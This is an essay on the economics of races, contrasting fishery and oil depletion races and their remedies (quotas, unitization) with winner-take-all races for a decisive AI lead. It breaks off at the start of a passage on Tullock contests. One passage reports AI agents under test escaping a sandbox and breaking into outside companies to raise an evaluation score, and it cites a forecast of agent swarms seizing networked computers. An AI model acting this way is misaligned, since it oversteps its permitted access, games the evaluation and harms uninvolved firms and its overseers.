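# Common-pool depletion races and winner-take-all races for decisive AI advantage

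## Two kinds of race and the argument that separates them

In economics, a race is a competition in which speed decides who gets what. Two kinds matter for the debate over artificial intelligence (AI). In a depletion race, such as one between fishing fleets or oil drillers, each party hurries to take units from a shared stock before others do, and so damages or wastes the stock. In a prize race, such as one between inventors seeking the same patent, effort or speed decides who gets a single reward. In the summer and autumn of 2026, staff and then heads of the leading AI companies called for ways to slow their own field. Which kind of race these companies are in matters in practice because governments already know how to end some depletion races.

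The halibut fishery off Alaska became an extreme case of a depletion race. The season shrank from about 125 days in 1975 to about 25 in 1980. By the late 1980s, according to Kotlarov's *Development and Evolution of the Alaska Halibut and Sablefish Fisheries* (2018), thousands of boats raced for two or three days before regulators closed the fishery again. A fish belonged to the crew that hauled it aboard, so a crew that worked slowly went home with less. Boats crowded the grounds and lost gear, people died, and buyers got lower-quality fish.

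AI companies are racing instead for a decisive lead. Amodei (2026), the head of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. The first company or country to automate that work fully might pull far enough ahead of everyone else to keep its lead for a long time. A company that comes second may find nothing comparable left to win, even though the competition doesn't deplete any stock of AI capability.

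A frontier developer is a company or state project that builds the most capable AI systems of its time. Californian law uses a narrower definition based on computing power. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the policy archive AGORA's copy of the state's Senate Bill 53, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Because a fixed threshold soon becomes outdated, the law also requires a state department to recommend updates every year, starting by January 2027.

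### Rivalry, excludability and externality

Economists sort goods by two properties. A good is rival when one person's use leaves less for others, as when a halibut caught by one boat is no longer available to the rest. A good is excludable when its owner can practically keep others from using it. A loaf of bread is both rival and excludable. Public radio is neither, since anyone can tune in and no listener uses up the signal. *The Drama of the Commons* (Dietz, Dolšak and colleagues, 2002) classes it as a public good, along with scientific knowledge and world peace. The usual problem with public goods is that people use them without paying, known as free riding, so too little gets produced.

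A common-pool resource is rival but hard to fence off, like fish in the open sea or an oil reservoir under many separate plots of land. People take too much of it, or take it too fast, because of an externality, a cost that falls on someone other than the person who causes it. Every extra boat makes fish scarcer and so makes each pound more expensive for the other boats to catch. As Dietz and colleagues explain, each fisher counts the cost of his or her own effort but not the cost to the others. In the standard model of an open fishery, the fleet therefore fishes harder than would maximize either its profit or its sustainable catch.

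### Why people reach for fishing and oil

The halibut race continued even though, as Kotlarov describes, those involved broadly agreed that something had to change, but had little agreement on what. Even a skipper who saw the waste could not stop it alone, because other boats took any fish that one boat left and the season closed just as early. Dietz and colleagues make the same point about shared resources in general, arguing that if you hold back and your neighbours do not, the resource collapses anyway and you have lost your share.

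Public rules slowly ended the race. The regional fishery council voted in the early 1980s to freeze entry, but the US Secretary of Commerce rejected the freeze. In 1991 the council voted seven to four for individual quotas, which give each holder a guaranteed share of the total catch limit. The quotas took effect in 1995. Seasons have since averaged 145 days, Kotlarov reports, and deaths at sea have fallen. The scheme is now the largest of its type in the United States, according to NOAA Fisheries' *Pacific Halibut and Sablefish Individual Fishing Quota (IFQ) Program in Alaska*.

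Oil drillers fell into a similar trap. Oil moves through porous rock towards the well that draws on it, and American courts held that it belonged to the owner whose well brought it up, so a landowner who waited could lose oil to the neighbours. Oil-producing states responded with output limits and unitization, which means running a field as one operation and dividing the proceeds among the owners in fixed shares.

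AI developers now describe their own position in much the same way. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, which the blogger thezvi reprints in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. They wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a slowdown in case the world comes to need one, but they did not ask for a slowdown itself.

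Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two parties does better by betraying the other whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off if both betray than if both cooperate. All the laboratories might be safer if they slowed together, but one that slows alone risks commercial and strategic defeat. In September the heads of several rival companies called for a slowdown within days of one another, but as Martin observed in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wanted to go first without some assurance about the other. Amodei unilaterally committed Anthropic to admitting outside evaluators, but left limits on the rate of progress to agreement across the industry and between governments.

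The comparison with the commons is older than this episode. Six years earlier, *The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (LaCroix and Mohseni, 2020) treated responsible AI development as a social dilemma. In all these accounts, the incentives are similar to those in a commons. The parties can see that the race is harmful, but none of them can end it by stopping on its own. That similarity alone would suggest trying a public rule of the kind that worked for halibut.

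### The argument against the precedent

The objection is that fishing boats and AI laboratories are racing for different kinds of thing, and that the remedy for the boats depended on what they were racing for. In numbered steps it runs:

1. Quotas and unitization work by guaranteeing each party a share, so that hurrying gains nothing.
2. Such a guarantee needs a good that people can divide, and that keeps its value while they leave it alone.
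3. The main prize of an AI race is a single position that goes to the first to arrive.
4. Nobody can bind the winner in advance to compensate the losers.
5. So the remedies for fishing and oil do not carry over to AI.

The halibut record supports the opening premise that a guaranteed share is what ends the race. Alaska's halibut had been under scientific catch limits since the early twentieth century, long before the two-day seasons. The limit capped the total catch but guaranteed no one a share of it. Managers kept to the limit by shortening the season, and crews responded by fishing faster. When the council proposed its freeze on new boats, the White House budget office objected that a freeze alone would not end the race for fish, and favored individual quotas instead. If that diagnosis is right, it matters for AI, because a cap on the pace of development also sets a limit without guaranteeing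 anyone a share.

Halibut suit such a guarantee well. Regulators can multiply a percentage share by the year's catch limit to get a weight in pounds, which a buyer can check at the dock. The holder loses little by waiting, because a fish left in the sea in spring is still there to catch in autumn. The same is true of oil left in the ground, provided that no neighbour can pump it out in the meantime. A percentage share would give its holder no reason to slow down if the thing being shared vanished or a rival could take all of it.

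The most disputed premise is that an AI race has a winner-take-all prize. The strong version holds that the winner gains a decisive strategic advantage, a technological lead large enough for lasting dominance over all rivals. The forum post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes a blunt statement of it: "Winner takes all, and there is no pause button." Weaker versions are common among people who want to slow AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposes legal speed limits on AI development but also insists that authoritarian states must not build AI first. First place is hard to divide, because two laboratories that are exactly level have no lead to share.

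*Why AGI is not like climate change*, a blog post by act65 (2025), covers the consequences for cooperation. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. The post ranks the outcomes of a two-player race from 1 (worst) to 4 (best) for each player and for humanity as a third party. Each cell in the table lists the two players' rankings, then humanity's. Where only one player races, that player's ranking comes first.

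| | Fishing, short run | Fishing, long run | AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3, 3, 3 | 4, 4, 4 | 3, 3, 4 |
| One races, one holds back | 4, 1, 2 | 3, 1, 2 | 4, 1, 2 |
| Both race | 2, 2, 1 | 2, 2, 1 | 2, 2, 1 |

In the short run, fishing is a prisoner's dilemma. A fisher gains by racing whether the other holds back (4 beats 3) or races (2 beats 1). As overfishing depletes the sea, racing yields less, and a healthy fishery becomes worth more than any quick haul. A fisher who expects the other to hold back then prefers to hold back too. act65 sees nothing in AI that would produce the same change. Capability does not run out with use, and a first mover may even compound its lead. The contest may have only one round, leaving no later chance to punish a cheat. A rival's progress or carelessness also stays mostly hidden, whereas everyone can see a fishery collapse.

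The numbers are assumed, not measured, and illustrate the direction of incentives. Even in the long-run column, a halibut fisher who expects the others to race does better by racing (2 against 1), and the Alaskan boats kept racing until regulators stepped in. act65 allows for this and relies on treaties, quotas and enforcement to make restraint safe before the stock is gone. The table suggests that such institutions would have less support from the parties' own incentives in AI, because they would have to restrain those who still expect to gain by breaking out.

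If a prize cannot be divided, one party could still win it and pay the others, but the others may have no way to make the winner pay. Economists and political scientists speak of a commitment problem when a deal that would benefit everyone fails because one party will later be able and willing to break it. A halibut boat that exceeds its quota answers to fisheries officers and the Coast Guard, however large its catch, but the winner of an AI race might answer to nobody. act65 contrasts this with nuclear weapons: a state that suffers a nuclear attack can still strike back, while the loser of a race to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) would have no comparable means of retaliation. The losers would then have to rely on the winner's goodwill for a share of the gains. This argument depends heavily on the size of the lead, because a winner only slightly ahead would still face courts,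 governments and rivals with some power to make it keep its promise.

### The counterclaim: something shared is also at stake

All five steps concern the prize. The main counterclaim is that an AI race also endangers a shared good, safety from a catastrophe that the racers might cause. In a small example from July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a locked test environment, reached the open internet and broke into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation, as Axios reported. The harm fell partly on firms with no stake in the test, which makes it an economic externality.

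The damage was slight, but Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents, equally out of control, could take over much of the world's networked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That is one executive's forecast, but lawmakers also take the general danger seriously. The Californian law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage.

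If haste raises that risk, each developer uses up some of a safety margin that everyone depends on, much as each boat takes from a shared stock of fish, and ignores the part of the danger that falls on others. The AI race would then be a depletion race as well as a contest for a prize. Micah Carroll, an OpenAI researcher who signed the July statement, fears a race in which "no nation will win, and we will all lose together", in a comment that thezvi reprints. Someone who holds this view can accept that the prize is indivisible and that nothing binds the winner, and still think that something carries over from fishing, because a limit might protect everyone's safety without dividing the prize. A defender of the five steps will answer that nobody can measure safety the way they can weigh fish at a dock, and that the prize still tempts each party to break the limit.

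The danger also affects what the racers themselves stand to gain, which act65 calls the strongest objection to the whole picture. Racing earns the top payoff only if the racer can control what it builds, and racing makes that less likely. If the true value of breaking out is closer to 1 than to 4, the AGI column begins to look like the long-run fishery, where a party that expects the other to show restraint prefers restraint as well. But racers act on the payoffs they believe in. Fishers can watch their catches shrink, whereas evidence of models escaping control would have to persuade AI developers that the payoff is lower before one of them builds a system that cannot be recalled.

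## Depletion races: how a shared stock is wasted and how shares stop the rush

Economists could explain overcrowded fisheries decades before Alaska's halibut season shrank to a few days. In the summer of 1951, the Canadian economist H. Scott Gordon surveyed Prince Edward Island's fishing industry for the national fisheries department. Several of the island's fisheries, especially lobster, looked inefficient because wages were low and landings had not risen in years, although the numbers of traps and fishermen had grown substantially. *Building Integrated Models in Environmental and Natural Resource Economics* (Parent, Mouysset and colleagues, 2024) traces how Gordon developed this observation into his 1954 general theory of what happens to a resource that anyone may use.

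In the theory, a newcomer to a fishery expects to catch about as much as the average boat and joins if that would cover the cost, even though some of those fish would otherwise have gone to other boats. Boats therefore keep joining after the fish they add to the total catch are worth less than the boats cost to run.

### The open-access model

The economist Steven Cheung completed the theory in 1970 by working out what any given number of users would do. Lueck and Miceli (2004), in *Property Rights and Property Law*, set out the result. Suppose that n owners send boats to the same fishing ground and that nobody can keep anybody else out, which economists call open access. Owner i sends xᵢ boats, the whole fleet comes to X boats, and the catch is worth f(X), which rises more slowly with each boat added. A fish belongs to the boat that lands it, and the boats are alike, so each owner gets the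 fraction xᵢ/X of the catch. At a cost of c per boat, owner i earns

(xᵢ/X) · f(X) − c · xᵢ

Each owner adds boats until one more would no longer pay for itself. If all n owners are alike, the fleet settles at the size where

(1/n) · f′(X) + (1 − 1/n) · f(X)/X = c

Here f′(X) is the marginal product, the value that one more boat adds to the fleet's catch, and f(X)/X is the average product, the value that each boat takes home. For a sole owner (n = 1), only the marginal product counts, because any fish that an extra boat takes from the others are fish the owner would have caught anyway. As n grows, the weight shifts towards the average product, and an owner who is one of very many ignores the damage to other boats. Gordon had asserted that boats would enter until average product equalled cost. Cheung showed that this is exactly true only in the limit of infinitely many users.

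Suppose X boats land a total catch of f(X) = 20X − X², and each boat costs 4. The marginal product is 20 − 2X, so a sole owner stops at 8 boats, lands 96, pays 32 and keeps 64. If a stranger then adds a ninth boat, it catches 11 at a cost of 4, and the stranger gains 7. But the total catch rises only from 96 to 99, and the owner loses 8 because each of the original eight boats now catches 11 instead of 12.

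Under open access, boats keep arriving until the average product, 20 − X, falls to 4. That happens at 16 boats, which land 64 and cost 64, so nobody makes a profit. For cases in between, the equation gives a fleet of 16n/(n + 1) boats.

| Equal owners | Boats | Catch | Cost | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 96 | 32 | 64 |
| 3 | 12 | 96 | 48 | 48 |
| 7 | 14 | 84 | 56 | 28 |
| 15 | 15 | 75 | 60 | 15 |
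| Unlimited | 16 | 64 | 64 | 0 |

Three owners together catch exactly as much as one owner would, but they use 50% more boats. With more owners, the total catch falls. The largest possible catch is 100 and takes 10 boats, which is more boats than would earn the most money. Economists call this kind of loss rent dissipation, meaning that the costs of competing for a resource use up its net value.

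The loss is total only if all users are alike. Lueck and Miceli point out that in a mixed fleet, the owners of the boats with the lowest costs still make money under open access, so they may have good reason to oppose any reform. This is one explanation for how long such races can last.

The model also leaves out time. Johnston (2005), in *The Rule of Capture and the Economic Dynamics of Natural Resource Use*, adds it by letting the stock change each year by its natural growth minus the harvest, while boats enter or leave until profits are zero. A large stock attracts boats, the boats run it down, fishing stops paying, some boats leave and the stock recovers. Johnston argues that open access usually leads to such cycles and drives a species to extinction only under particular biological and economic conditions. Johnston blames the worst collapses on government subsidies that kept boats fishing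 when they would otherwise have quit.

### The rule of capture, at sea and underground

The assumption that each boat keeps what it lands comes from the law. First possession is the rule that an unowned thing belongs to whoever takes hold of it first. The rule of capture applies this to units taken from a stock, such as fish or barrels of oil, while the stock itself stays unowned. If the first to arrive can claim the whole stock, the race is for a single prize. American judges still cite *Pierson v. Post*, an 1805 New York case about a hunted fox. A federal appeals court relied on it in a 1996 case about the Alaskan halibut quotas, explaining that "to get title to a fish, a fisherman has to catch it" before someone else does. Each fisherman therefore has a reason to buy a large, fast boat.

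Macinko and Bromley, in *Property and Fisheries for the Twenty-First Century*, quote that ruling and object to the judges' assumption that a stock without an owner will decline. Halibut off Alaska were not declining before the quotas, and the head of the federal fisheries agency at the time had described the fishery as healthy. Catch limits had protected the fish, and the race wasted boats, labour and lives instead. That outcome is closer to the three-owner row of the table than to the bottom row.

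In an oil field, the rush also damages the stock. Gordon named petroleum as another case of the same problem. The rule of capture let landowners keep oil that their wells drew from under neighbouring land, so owners in the early American fields drilled along their boundaries, and their neighbours responded by drilling on the other side.

Pressure from gas dissolved in the oil, a cap of gas above it, or water below it pushes oil into a well. Rapid pumping from many wells uses up that pressure. Gas bubbles out of the oil, as it does from an opened bottle of soda, and escapes up the wells, leaving the remaining oil thicker and slower to flow. Water can also break through to some wells and cut off pockets of oil behind it. Slower pumping from fewer, better-placed wells would have recovered much of the oil left behind. Unlike a fish stock, which can regrow once the boats leave, an oil field doesn't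 regain lost pressure by itself, so operators have to pay to inject gas or water.

### A total limit on its own

The obvious remedy is to cap the total catch, as managers did for halibut long before individual quotas, and this can protect the fish well. *Effects of Management Tactics on Meeting Conservation Objectives for Western North American Groundfish Fisheries* covers bottom-dwelling species from British Columbia, Alaska and the US west coast. Even without individual quotas, stocks under a fleet-wide limit generally stayed within their management targets, provided that the limits followed scientific advice and officials enforced them.

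However, a limit on the total catch leaves the reason to hurry in place, as the two-day halibut seasons showed, and can even strengthen it. Suppose a regulator limits the yearly catch in the example to 96, the amount a sole owner would land, but lets anyone fish. Suppose also that each boat's cost of 4 goes mainly on buying and fitting it out, so a shorter season does not reduce it. Boats will join until there are 24, when an equal split of the catch gives each one 4, just enough to cover its cost. They will land the limit in a third of the season, because 24 boats fishing for a third of the time put the same pressure on the stock as the sole owner's 8 boats fishing throughout. The stock is as safe as under a sole owner, but the cost of the 16 unnecessary boats uses up the whole profit of 64.

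Without a limit, the fleet would have stopped growing at 16 boats, because crowding would have cut the catch and discouraged newcomers. The limit keeps the catch high and so keeps attracting them. The economists Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith likewise warn in *Slowing the race to fish* that an industry-wide limit leaves fish for the future but can make the racing worse. Boats may also exceed the limit. Off Alaska, the season became so short that managers could not always close it in time. According to the North Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Twenty-Year Review of the Pacific Halibut and Sablefish Individual Fishing Quota Management* (2016), boats landed an average of 48.2 million pounds of halibut a year from 1992 to 1994, while the limits averaged 47.1 million.

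Oil regulators had a similar problem. States that capped production often based each operator's allowance partly on the number of wells. Operators stopped racing to pump but kept racing to drill wells the field did not need, because another well could increase their allowance.

### Limiting the number of boats

A government can limit the number of boats by issuing a fixed number of licences. This keeps newcomers out, but the licence holders still divide the catch according to how hard each one fishes, and they can buy bigger engines, carry more gear and hire more hands. If X in the example measures fishing power instead of the number of boats, eight equal licence holders who are free to upgrade will end up with the power of about 14 boats. Together they will earn about 25, when they could have earned 64. Regulators can respond with rules on gear, trip limits and closed seasons. *Quantifying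 the economic effects of different fishery management regimes in two otherwise similar fisheries* explains that such controls limit effort by making it more expensive. They may save the stock, but they waste much of its economic value.

Governments have also paid boat owners to stop fishing. The US Pacific Coast Groundfish Buyback Program retired more than a third of its fleet's capacity for $46 million, through an auction in which owners bid the price they would accept to leave. Strabo, Reimer and Sanchirico (2026) estimate the benefit to the remaining vessels by comparing ports that lost much of their capacity with ports that lost less. A buyback of this kind reduces the number of boats, but the remaining owners still have the same reason to outfish one another.

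### Individual quotas

An individual quota entitles each owner to a fixed amount of fish instead of the fraction xᵢ/X of the catch, which an owner could raise by sending more boats. Suppose the two owners in the example each hold a quota of 48. Each sends 4 boats, lands 48, pays 16 and keeps 32, so together they earn 64, as much as a sole owner would. A fifth boat would cost its owner 4 and earn nothing, because four boats already fill the quota. Neither owner has to trust the other to hold back, as long as both trust the authorities to enforce the quotas. If one owner can fish more cheaply, that owner can buy or rent quota from the other.

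The way shares are handed out can start another race. The Alaskan council based them on past catches, which tempts people to fish harder to build a record. The council therefore counted only owners and leaseholders of vessels that had landed fish between 1988 and 1990. It based the size of each halibut share on the owner's best five years from 1984 to 1990. The council adopted the quota plan in 1991, when it was too late to earn a larger share by fishing more.

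Quotas lengthened the season immediately. The council's review divides the number of days on which boats fished by the greatest number on which they could have fished. For halibut, this ratio averaged 0.01 in the three years before quotas and stayed between 0.68 and 0.81 every year from 1995 to 2014. For sablefish, a deep-water species that came under quotas at the same time, it rose from 0.07 to at least 0.93. NOAA Fisheries (2024) lists a 2024 halibut season from March 15 to December 7, and the 2026 season opened on March 26 with the same closing date, according to National Fisherman's *Catch limits down slightly for Pacific halibut fishery*. Both seasons are much longer than the 145-day average that Kotlarov gives. The fleet also stayed within its catch limit every year from 1995 to 2015, usually landing slightly less than it was allowed.

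The quotas did not make halibut more plentiful. The catch limit rose to 59 million pounds in the early 2000s and then fell to 16 million in 2014, and biologists found no direct link between the quota program and the size of the stock. Yet in 2014 the fleet caught about a third as much fish as it had before quotas and earned $90 million, slightly more in real terms than its earlier average of $87 million. Prices had risen a great deal, partly because a crew with eight months to fish can deliver fresh halibut, while the two-day openings had flooded the processing plants and sent most of the catch to the freezer.

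British Columbia offers a rough comparison, because its boats fish for the same species in neighboring waters and got individual quotas in 1991, four years before Alaska. *Do Catch Shares Increase Prices?*, by Birkenbach, Kaczan and colleagues, collects earlier research, which found that Canadian prices rose by 22 to 34 percent and that the share of the catch wholesalers could sell fresh rose from 42 to 94 percent. Alaskan halibut, still under the old rules, continued to be frozen, and the premium for Canadian fish grew from 15 percent to 70 percent.

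One species in two places is weak evidence for a general rule, and a before-and-after comparison can credit a policy with changes caused by the market. Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith addressed both problems in their 2017 study of 39 US fisheries that adopted catch shares, a general term for systems that divide a total limit among individuals or groups. They paired each fishery with a similar one that had not made the change and compared how the timing of the catch shifted in each, so that any trend common to both would cancel out. On average, catch shares lengthened the season and spread out the landings, and the study's authors call the evidence strong. Critics had suspected that fisheries economists believed this without having tested it, and *Slowing the race to fish* treats the suspicion as understandable.

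Some fishing seasons got shorter instead. Birkenbach (2018), in *More Value From the Same Fish*, reports that in New England the cod season lengthened while the haddock season contracted, relative to matched controls. The same boats catch both. Once a quota lets a crew spread out its fishing for the more valuable species, it may fit the cheaper one into whatever time is left. The later study of prices in the same 39 fisheries found that prices tended to rise for species with a good fresh market, while prices for some others fell. A guaranteed share removes the need to beat other boats, so owners choose when to fish for other reasons and usually, but not always, fish more slowly.

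This supports the first premise of the argument against the precedent, that quotas work by making it pointless to rush. Even Macinko and Bromley, who reject the usual claim that quotas succeed because they are private property, agree on the mechanism. They say success depends on assigning the catch in advance instead of leaving boats to compete for it.

### Unitization

Individual quotas would not be enough for an oil field, because where and how fast operators pump affects how much oil anyone can recover. Unitization replaces the separate operators with one, which corresponds to going from n owners back to one in the fishing model. An owner with a 10 percent share gets 10 percent of the proceeds wherever the oil comes up. The operator can leave wells undrilled, keep the pressure up, and inject gas or water where it helps the field most, even if that means shutting in a well on somebody's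 land.

Owners were often slow to agree to run a field as a unit, even though the gains are large and all of them can share in them. The economists Gary Libecap and Steven Wiggins showed in *The Influence of Private Contractual Failure on Regulation* (1985) that as late as 1975 only 38 percent of oil production in Oklahoma and 20 percent in Texas came from fields run wholly as units. Oklahoma let a large majority of owners compel the rest to join, while Texas relied on voluntary consent. In *Oil Field Unitization* (1985), they followed the negotiations over seven Texas units, which took between four and nine years.

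The owners kept pumping while they argued over the percentages. They could agree on things that anyone could count, such as wells and past production, but the value of a plot depended on how much oil lay beneath it and which way that oil would move. Each company had its own engineers and its own estimate, and an incentive to argue for whichever formula gave it the most. Owners whose neighbours' oil was flowing towards their plots did comparatively well out of the race and held out for a bigger share.

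Companies agreed more easily before anyone knew who had the good plots. On federal land, which covers much of Wyoming's oil country, government rules encouraged companies to form a unit before they explored. At that stage a company could accept a share based on acreage, because it had no private knowledge that would make it hold out for more. Most of Wyoming's production came from unitized fields.

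### Who gained and who lost

Critics of catch shares mostly accept that they slow the race, but object that when a government gives the shares away, the people already fishing there receive something valuable that everyone after them has to buy. In Alaska, the right to land one pound of halibut a year cost about $60 by 2017, according to Mongabay's *Protecting fish and fishers* (2017). Linda Behnken, who heads the Alaska Longline Fishermen's Association, told Mongabay that quotas are "great for the people who hold the quota" but make entry very hard for coastal residents without capital.

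In *The Pacific Halibut, Hippoglossus stenolepis, and Sablefish, Anoplopoma fimbria, Individual Fishing Quota Program*, Szymkowiak, Marrinan and Kasperski report that by 2014, after twenty years of the program, the halibut fishery had 73 percent fewer vessels and 44 percent fewer quota holders than at the start. Several thousand crew jobs had probably disappeared. Those who kept a job generally earned more over a season and found the work safer, but they had less bargaining power and received a smaller share of each catch. The study does not isolate the effect of the quotas from that of other changes in those years. Still, some job loss was almost inevitable with fewer boats landing the fish over a longer season, and employing fewer people was part of how the fishery saved money.

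The council had foreseen much of this. It capped how much quota one person could hold, tied shares to classes of vessel, mostly barred companies from buying quota, and required new holders to be on board when their fish came in. Some of these rules worked. Boats under 35 feet made up 38 percent of the halibut fleet before quotas and an average of 35 percent afterwards. The on-board requirement was less effective because the original recipients could send a hired skipper in their place. Hired skippers' share of the halibut catch rose from 13 percent in 1995 to a peak of 46 percent in 2010, and the quota holder typically kept half or more of the revenue. Small villages on the Gulf of Alaska lost quota as residents sold it, and from 2004 the council let 42 communities buy some back collectively.

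The pattern was similar elsewhere. According to a federal report cited by Mongabay, the northeastern United States had 601 groundfish vessels before catch shares and 450 after, with about 85 percent of earnings going to a fifth of the operations. Some concentration is the purpose of the reform, since the race had left too many boats. But a reform that rewards those already in the industry will look very different to people outside it, and both groups will have a say in whether it passes. If Macinko and Bromley are right that assigning the catch is what ends the race, a government could also lease out shares for limited periods and keep the proceeds for the public.

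### Conditions for success

These remedies relied on a product that people could divide and count. Halibut are nearly ideal for this, and the council split the catch into nearly 7,500 initial holdings. Even so, 92 percent of the holders received less than a quarter of one percent of the quota in their area, and many had too few pounds to pay for a trip. The council soon relaxed its rules to let holders combine small shares. Oil is just as easy to count once it is in a tank, but the Texas owners struggled because they had to divide it while it was still underground.

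The stock also had to keep its value while its users left it alone, as halibut and unitized oil largely do. When the price of oil changes, the owners bear the change together, because each holds a percentage of whatever the field turns out to be worth. Halibut quota holders likewise shared the loss when the fleet's catch limit fell by almost three-quarters. Each was allowed fewer pounds, but no one who waited a few months to fish lost their share of what remained.

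Shares can stop a rush only if outsiders are kept out. Feeny (1990) lists migratory fish, large bodies of water and the global atmosphere among the resources where exclusion is hardest. Foreign vessels took most of the sablefish off Alaska until Congress extended American control of fishing to 200 miles from shore in a 1976 law. Before that, a quota for American boats would mostly have saved fish for other countries' fleets. Halibut cross the border with Canada, so the two countries set catch limits through a joint commission founded by treaty. Outsiders are easier to exclude from an oil field, because drillers can find its edge and everyone with a right to drill into it has a deed.

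Finally, the shares had to stay enforceable for as long as people were waiting to use them. A skipper who puts off fishing until autumn relies on officials to stop others from exceeding their quotas in spring, and on the council not to redistribute the quota in the meantime. The Alaskan council has amended its program more than 70 times, but the shares have survived. Courts have treated them as something holders can sell, leave to their heirs and split in a divorce. Owners in an oil unit can likewise sue an operator for their percentage. In both industries the authority enforcing the shares was stronger than any holder, and stayed so however much fish or oil that holder brought in.

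## Racing for the whole prize: first possession, patents and contests

The halibut crews raced for one fish after another, but a rule of first possession can also award the whole resource at once. Wild bison, for example, could belong one by one to the hunters who kill them, or a whole living herd could belong to the first person to claim it. Lueck (1995), in *The Rule of First Possession and the Design of the Law*, showed that this difference determines what a race wastes.

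When hunters own only the bison they kill, nobody owns the herd and they overhunt it, much as boats overfish an open fishery. Someone who owns the whole herd also owns next year's calves and has no reason to overhunt. People then compete to claim the herd first, and they waste money and work by claiming it before it is worth what they spend.

Hunters on the plains owned only the animals they shot because, according to Lueck and Miceli, enforcing a claim to a live herd would have cost far too much. Land, veins of ore and inventions are easier to claim whole. A lasting lead in AI, if one can be won, resembles these because whoever gained it would hold a stream of future benefits rather than a single catch.

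### Claiming too early

Students who want free tickets to a popular college football game queue at the ticket office before dawn. Queuing adds no seats to the stadium and takes time they could have spent on something else. Haddock's *First Possession Versus Optimal Timing* lists this queue, frontier farms, patents and lobsters as cases where people give up something useful to secure a place in line.

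Lueck and Miceli's model shows how large the loss can be. An unowned asset, such as a tract of land, yields R a year at the start, and the yield grows at a rate g. The interest rate r is higher than g. Staking an enforceable claim costs C, once, and the claimant then keeps everything the asset yields. In today's money, a claim made in year t is worth

R · e^(−(r−g)t) / (r − g) − C · e^(−rt)

The left-hand term is the value of all the yield after year t, and the right-hand term is the cost of the claim. Someone with no rivals puts off claiming for as long as a year's interest on C is worth more than a year's yield. The best date is when the yield has grown to rC:

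tₛ = ln(rC/R) / g

With rivals, a claim made slightly before that date would still be profitable, so each tries to get in just ahead of the others. The date moves forward until no profit remains:

tᵣ = ln((r − g)C/R) / g

Suppose the tract yields 10 a year now, the yield grows by 3 percent a year, the interest rate is 5 percent and a claim costs 1,000.

| | Sole claimant | Race |
|---|---|---|
| Year of the claim | 53.6 | 23.1 |
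| Yearly yield at that date | 50 | 20 |
| Value of the yield, in today's money | 171 | 315 |
| Cost of the claim, in today's money | 68 | 315 |
| Net value | 103 | 0 |

The sole claimant waits until the land yields 50 a year, which covers the interest on 1,000. In the race, somebody claims the land when it yields only 20. For the next thirty years the owner earns less than the money would have earned in the bank, and these losses cancel all the later gains. The race doesn't harm the soil, but it uses up the land's entire net value. Making the claim more expensive doesn't help. If it cost 2,000, both dates would be 23 years later and the racers would still make no net gain.

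Haddock argues that land and inventions pose the same problem as migratory resources such as fish and oil, because any valuable, unclaimed asset open to the first taker is a common-pool asset. Rapid pumping can damage an oil field, but Haddock follows H. Scott Gordon in holding that a fishery loses less from damage to the stock than from the costs of racing to catch the fish. The Alaskan halibut record fits that view. Still, Lueck's distinction matters for choosing a remedy. A cap on the catch can save a fish stock even if the boats keep racing, but a cap may not help when people race to claim a whole asset, because there may be no stock to preserve.

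### Rivals who do not race

The profit disappears completely only if the rivals are alike. Suppose a railway company can stake the claim for 800, while a farmer would need 1,000. The farmer would claim in year 23.1 at the earliest, so the railway moves just before then and keeps a profit of 63 in today's money. With no rival, it would have waited until year 46, its best date, and made 119. If the farmer's cost were 2,000, the farmer would not move before year 46, so the railway could wait until then. Lueck and Miceli warn that such advantages may not last, because rivals can copy the cheaper method, and that companies may spend heavily to gain them.

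Rivals who know one another's strengths may not race at all. Lueck and Miceli cite this result from two studies of patent races, by Drew Fudenberg and colleagues (1983) and by Christopher Harris and John Vickers (1985). A company that knows it will lose has no reason to spend anything on the race, and once it stays out, the stronger company has no reason to hurry. This reasoning assumes that the weaker company cannot overtake. If it can work in secret or leap ahead with a lucky discovery, it may still enter, which gives the leader a reason to hurry.

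The most wasteful races are therefore those between near equals who cannot see each other's progress. Frontier AI developers will often be in that position, since they make much of their progress in private. If one developer were far ahead and everyone knew it, this theory would predict less of a rush, but the winner would have just as much power over everyone else.

Thompson and Kuhn (2017), in *Does Winning a Patent Race lead to more follow-on Innovation?*, devised a way to identify patent races in the data and found that they are common, especially in information technology. Lueck and Miceli report an unresolved disagreement among scholars about how much racing wastes. Some see homesteading and water claims as wasteful races, while others think that racing losses in homesteading, mining and patents were small.

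The pace of a race can also vary. Klein, Marlats and Ménager (2026) model investors who try a risky technology and learn the outcome only after a delay. Investment falls, stops and then restarts, but these pauses disappear when results come quickly. An investor who pauses for results risks letting a competitor succeed first. Investment would also rise and fall under the best plan for society, but the investors do not follow that plan.

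### The Tullock contest

In Lueck's model, the earliest claimant wins for certain. In many contests, extra effort only improves the odds. The economist Gordon Tullock described the standard version in 1980, and economists have since applied it to lobbying and patent races. Each of n players spends some amount xᵢ, and together they spend X. A player's chance of winning a prize worth V is the player's fraction of the total spending, like the chance of winning a raffle after buying xᵢ of the X tickets. The expected profit is

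(xᵢ/X) · V − xᵢ

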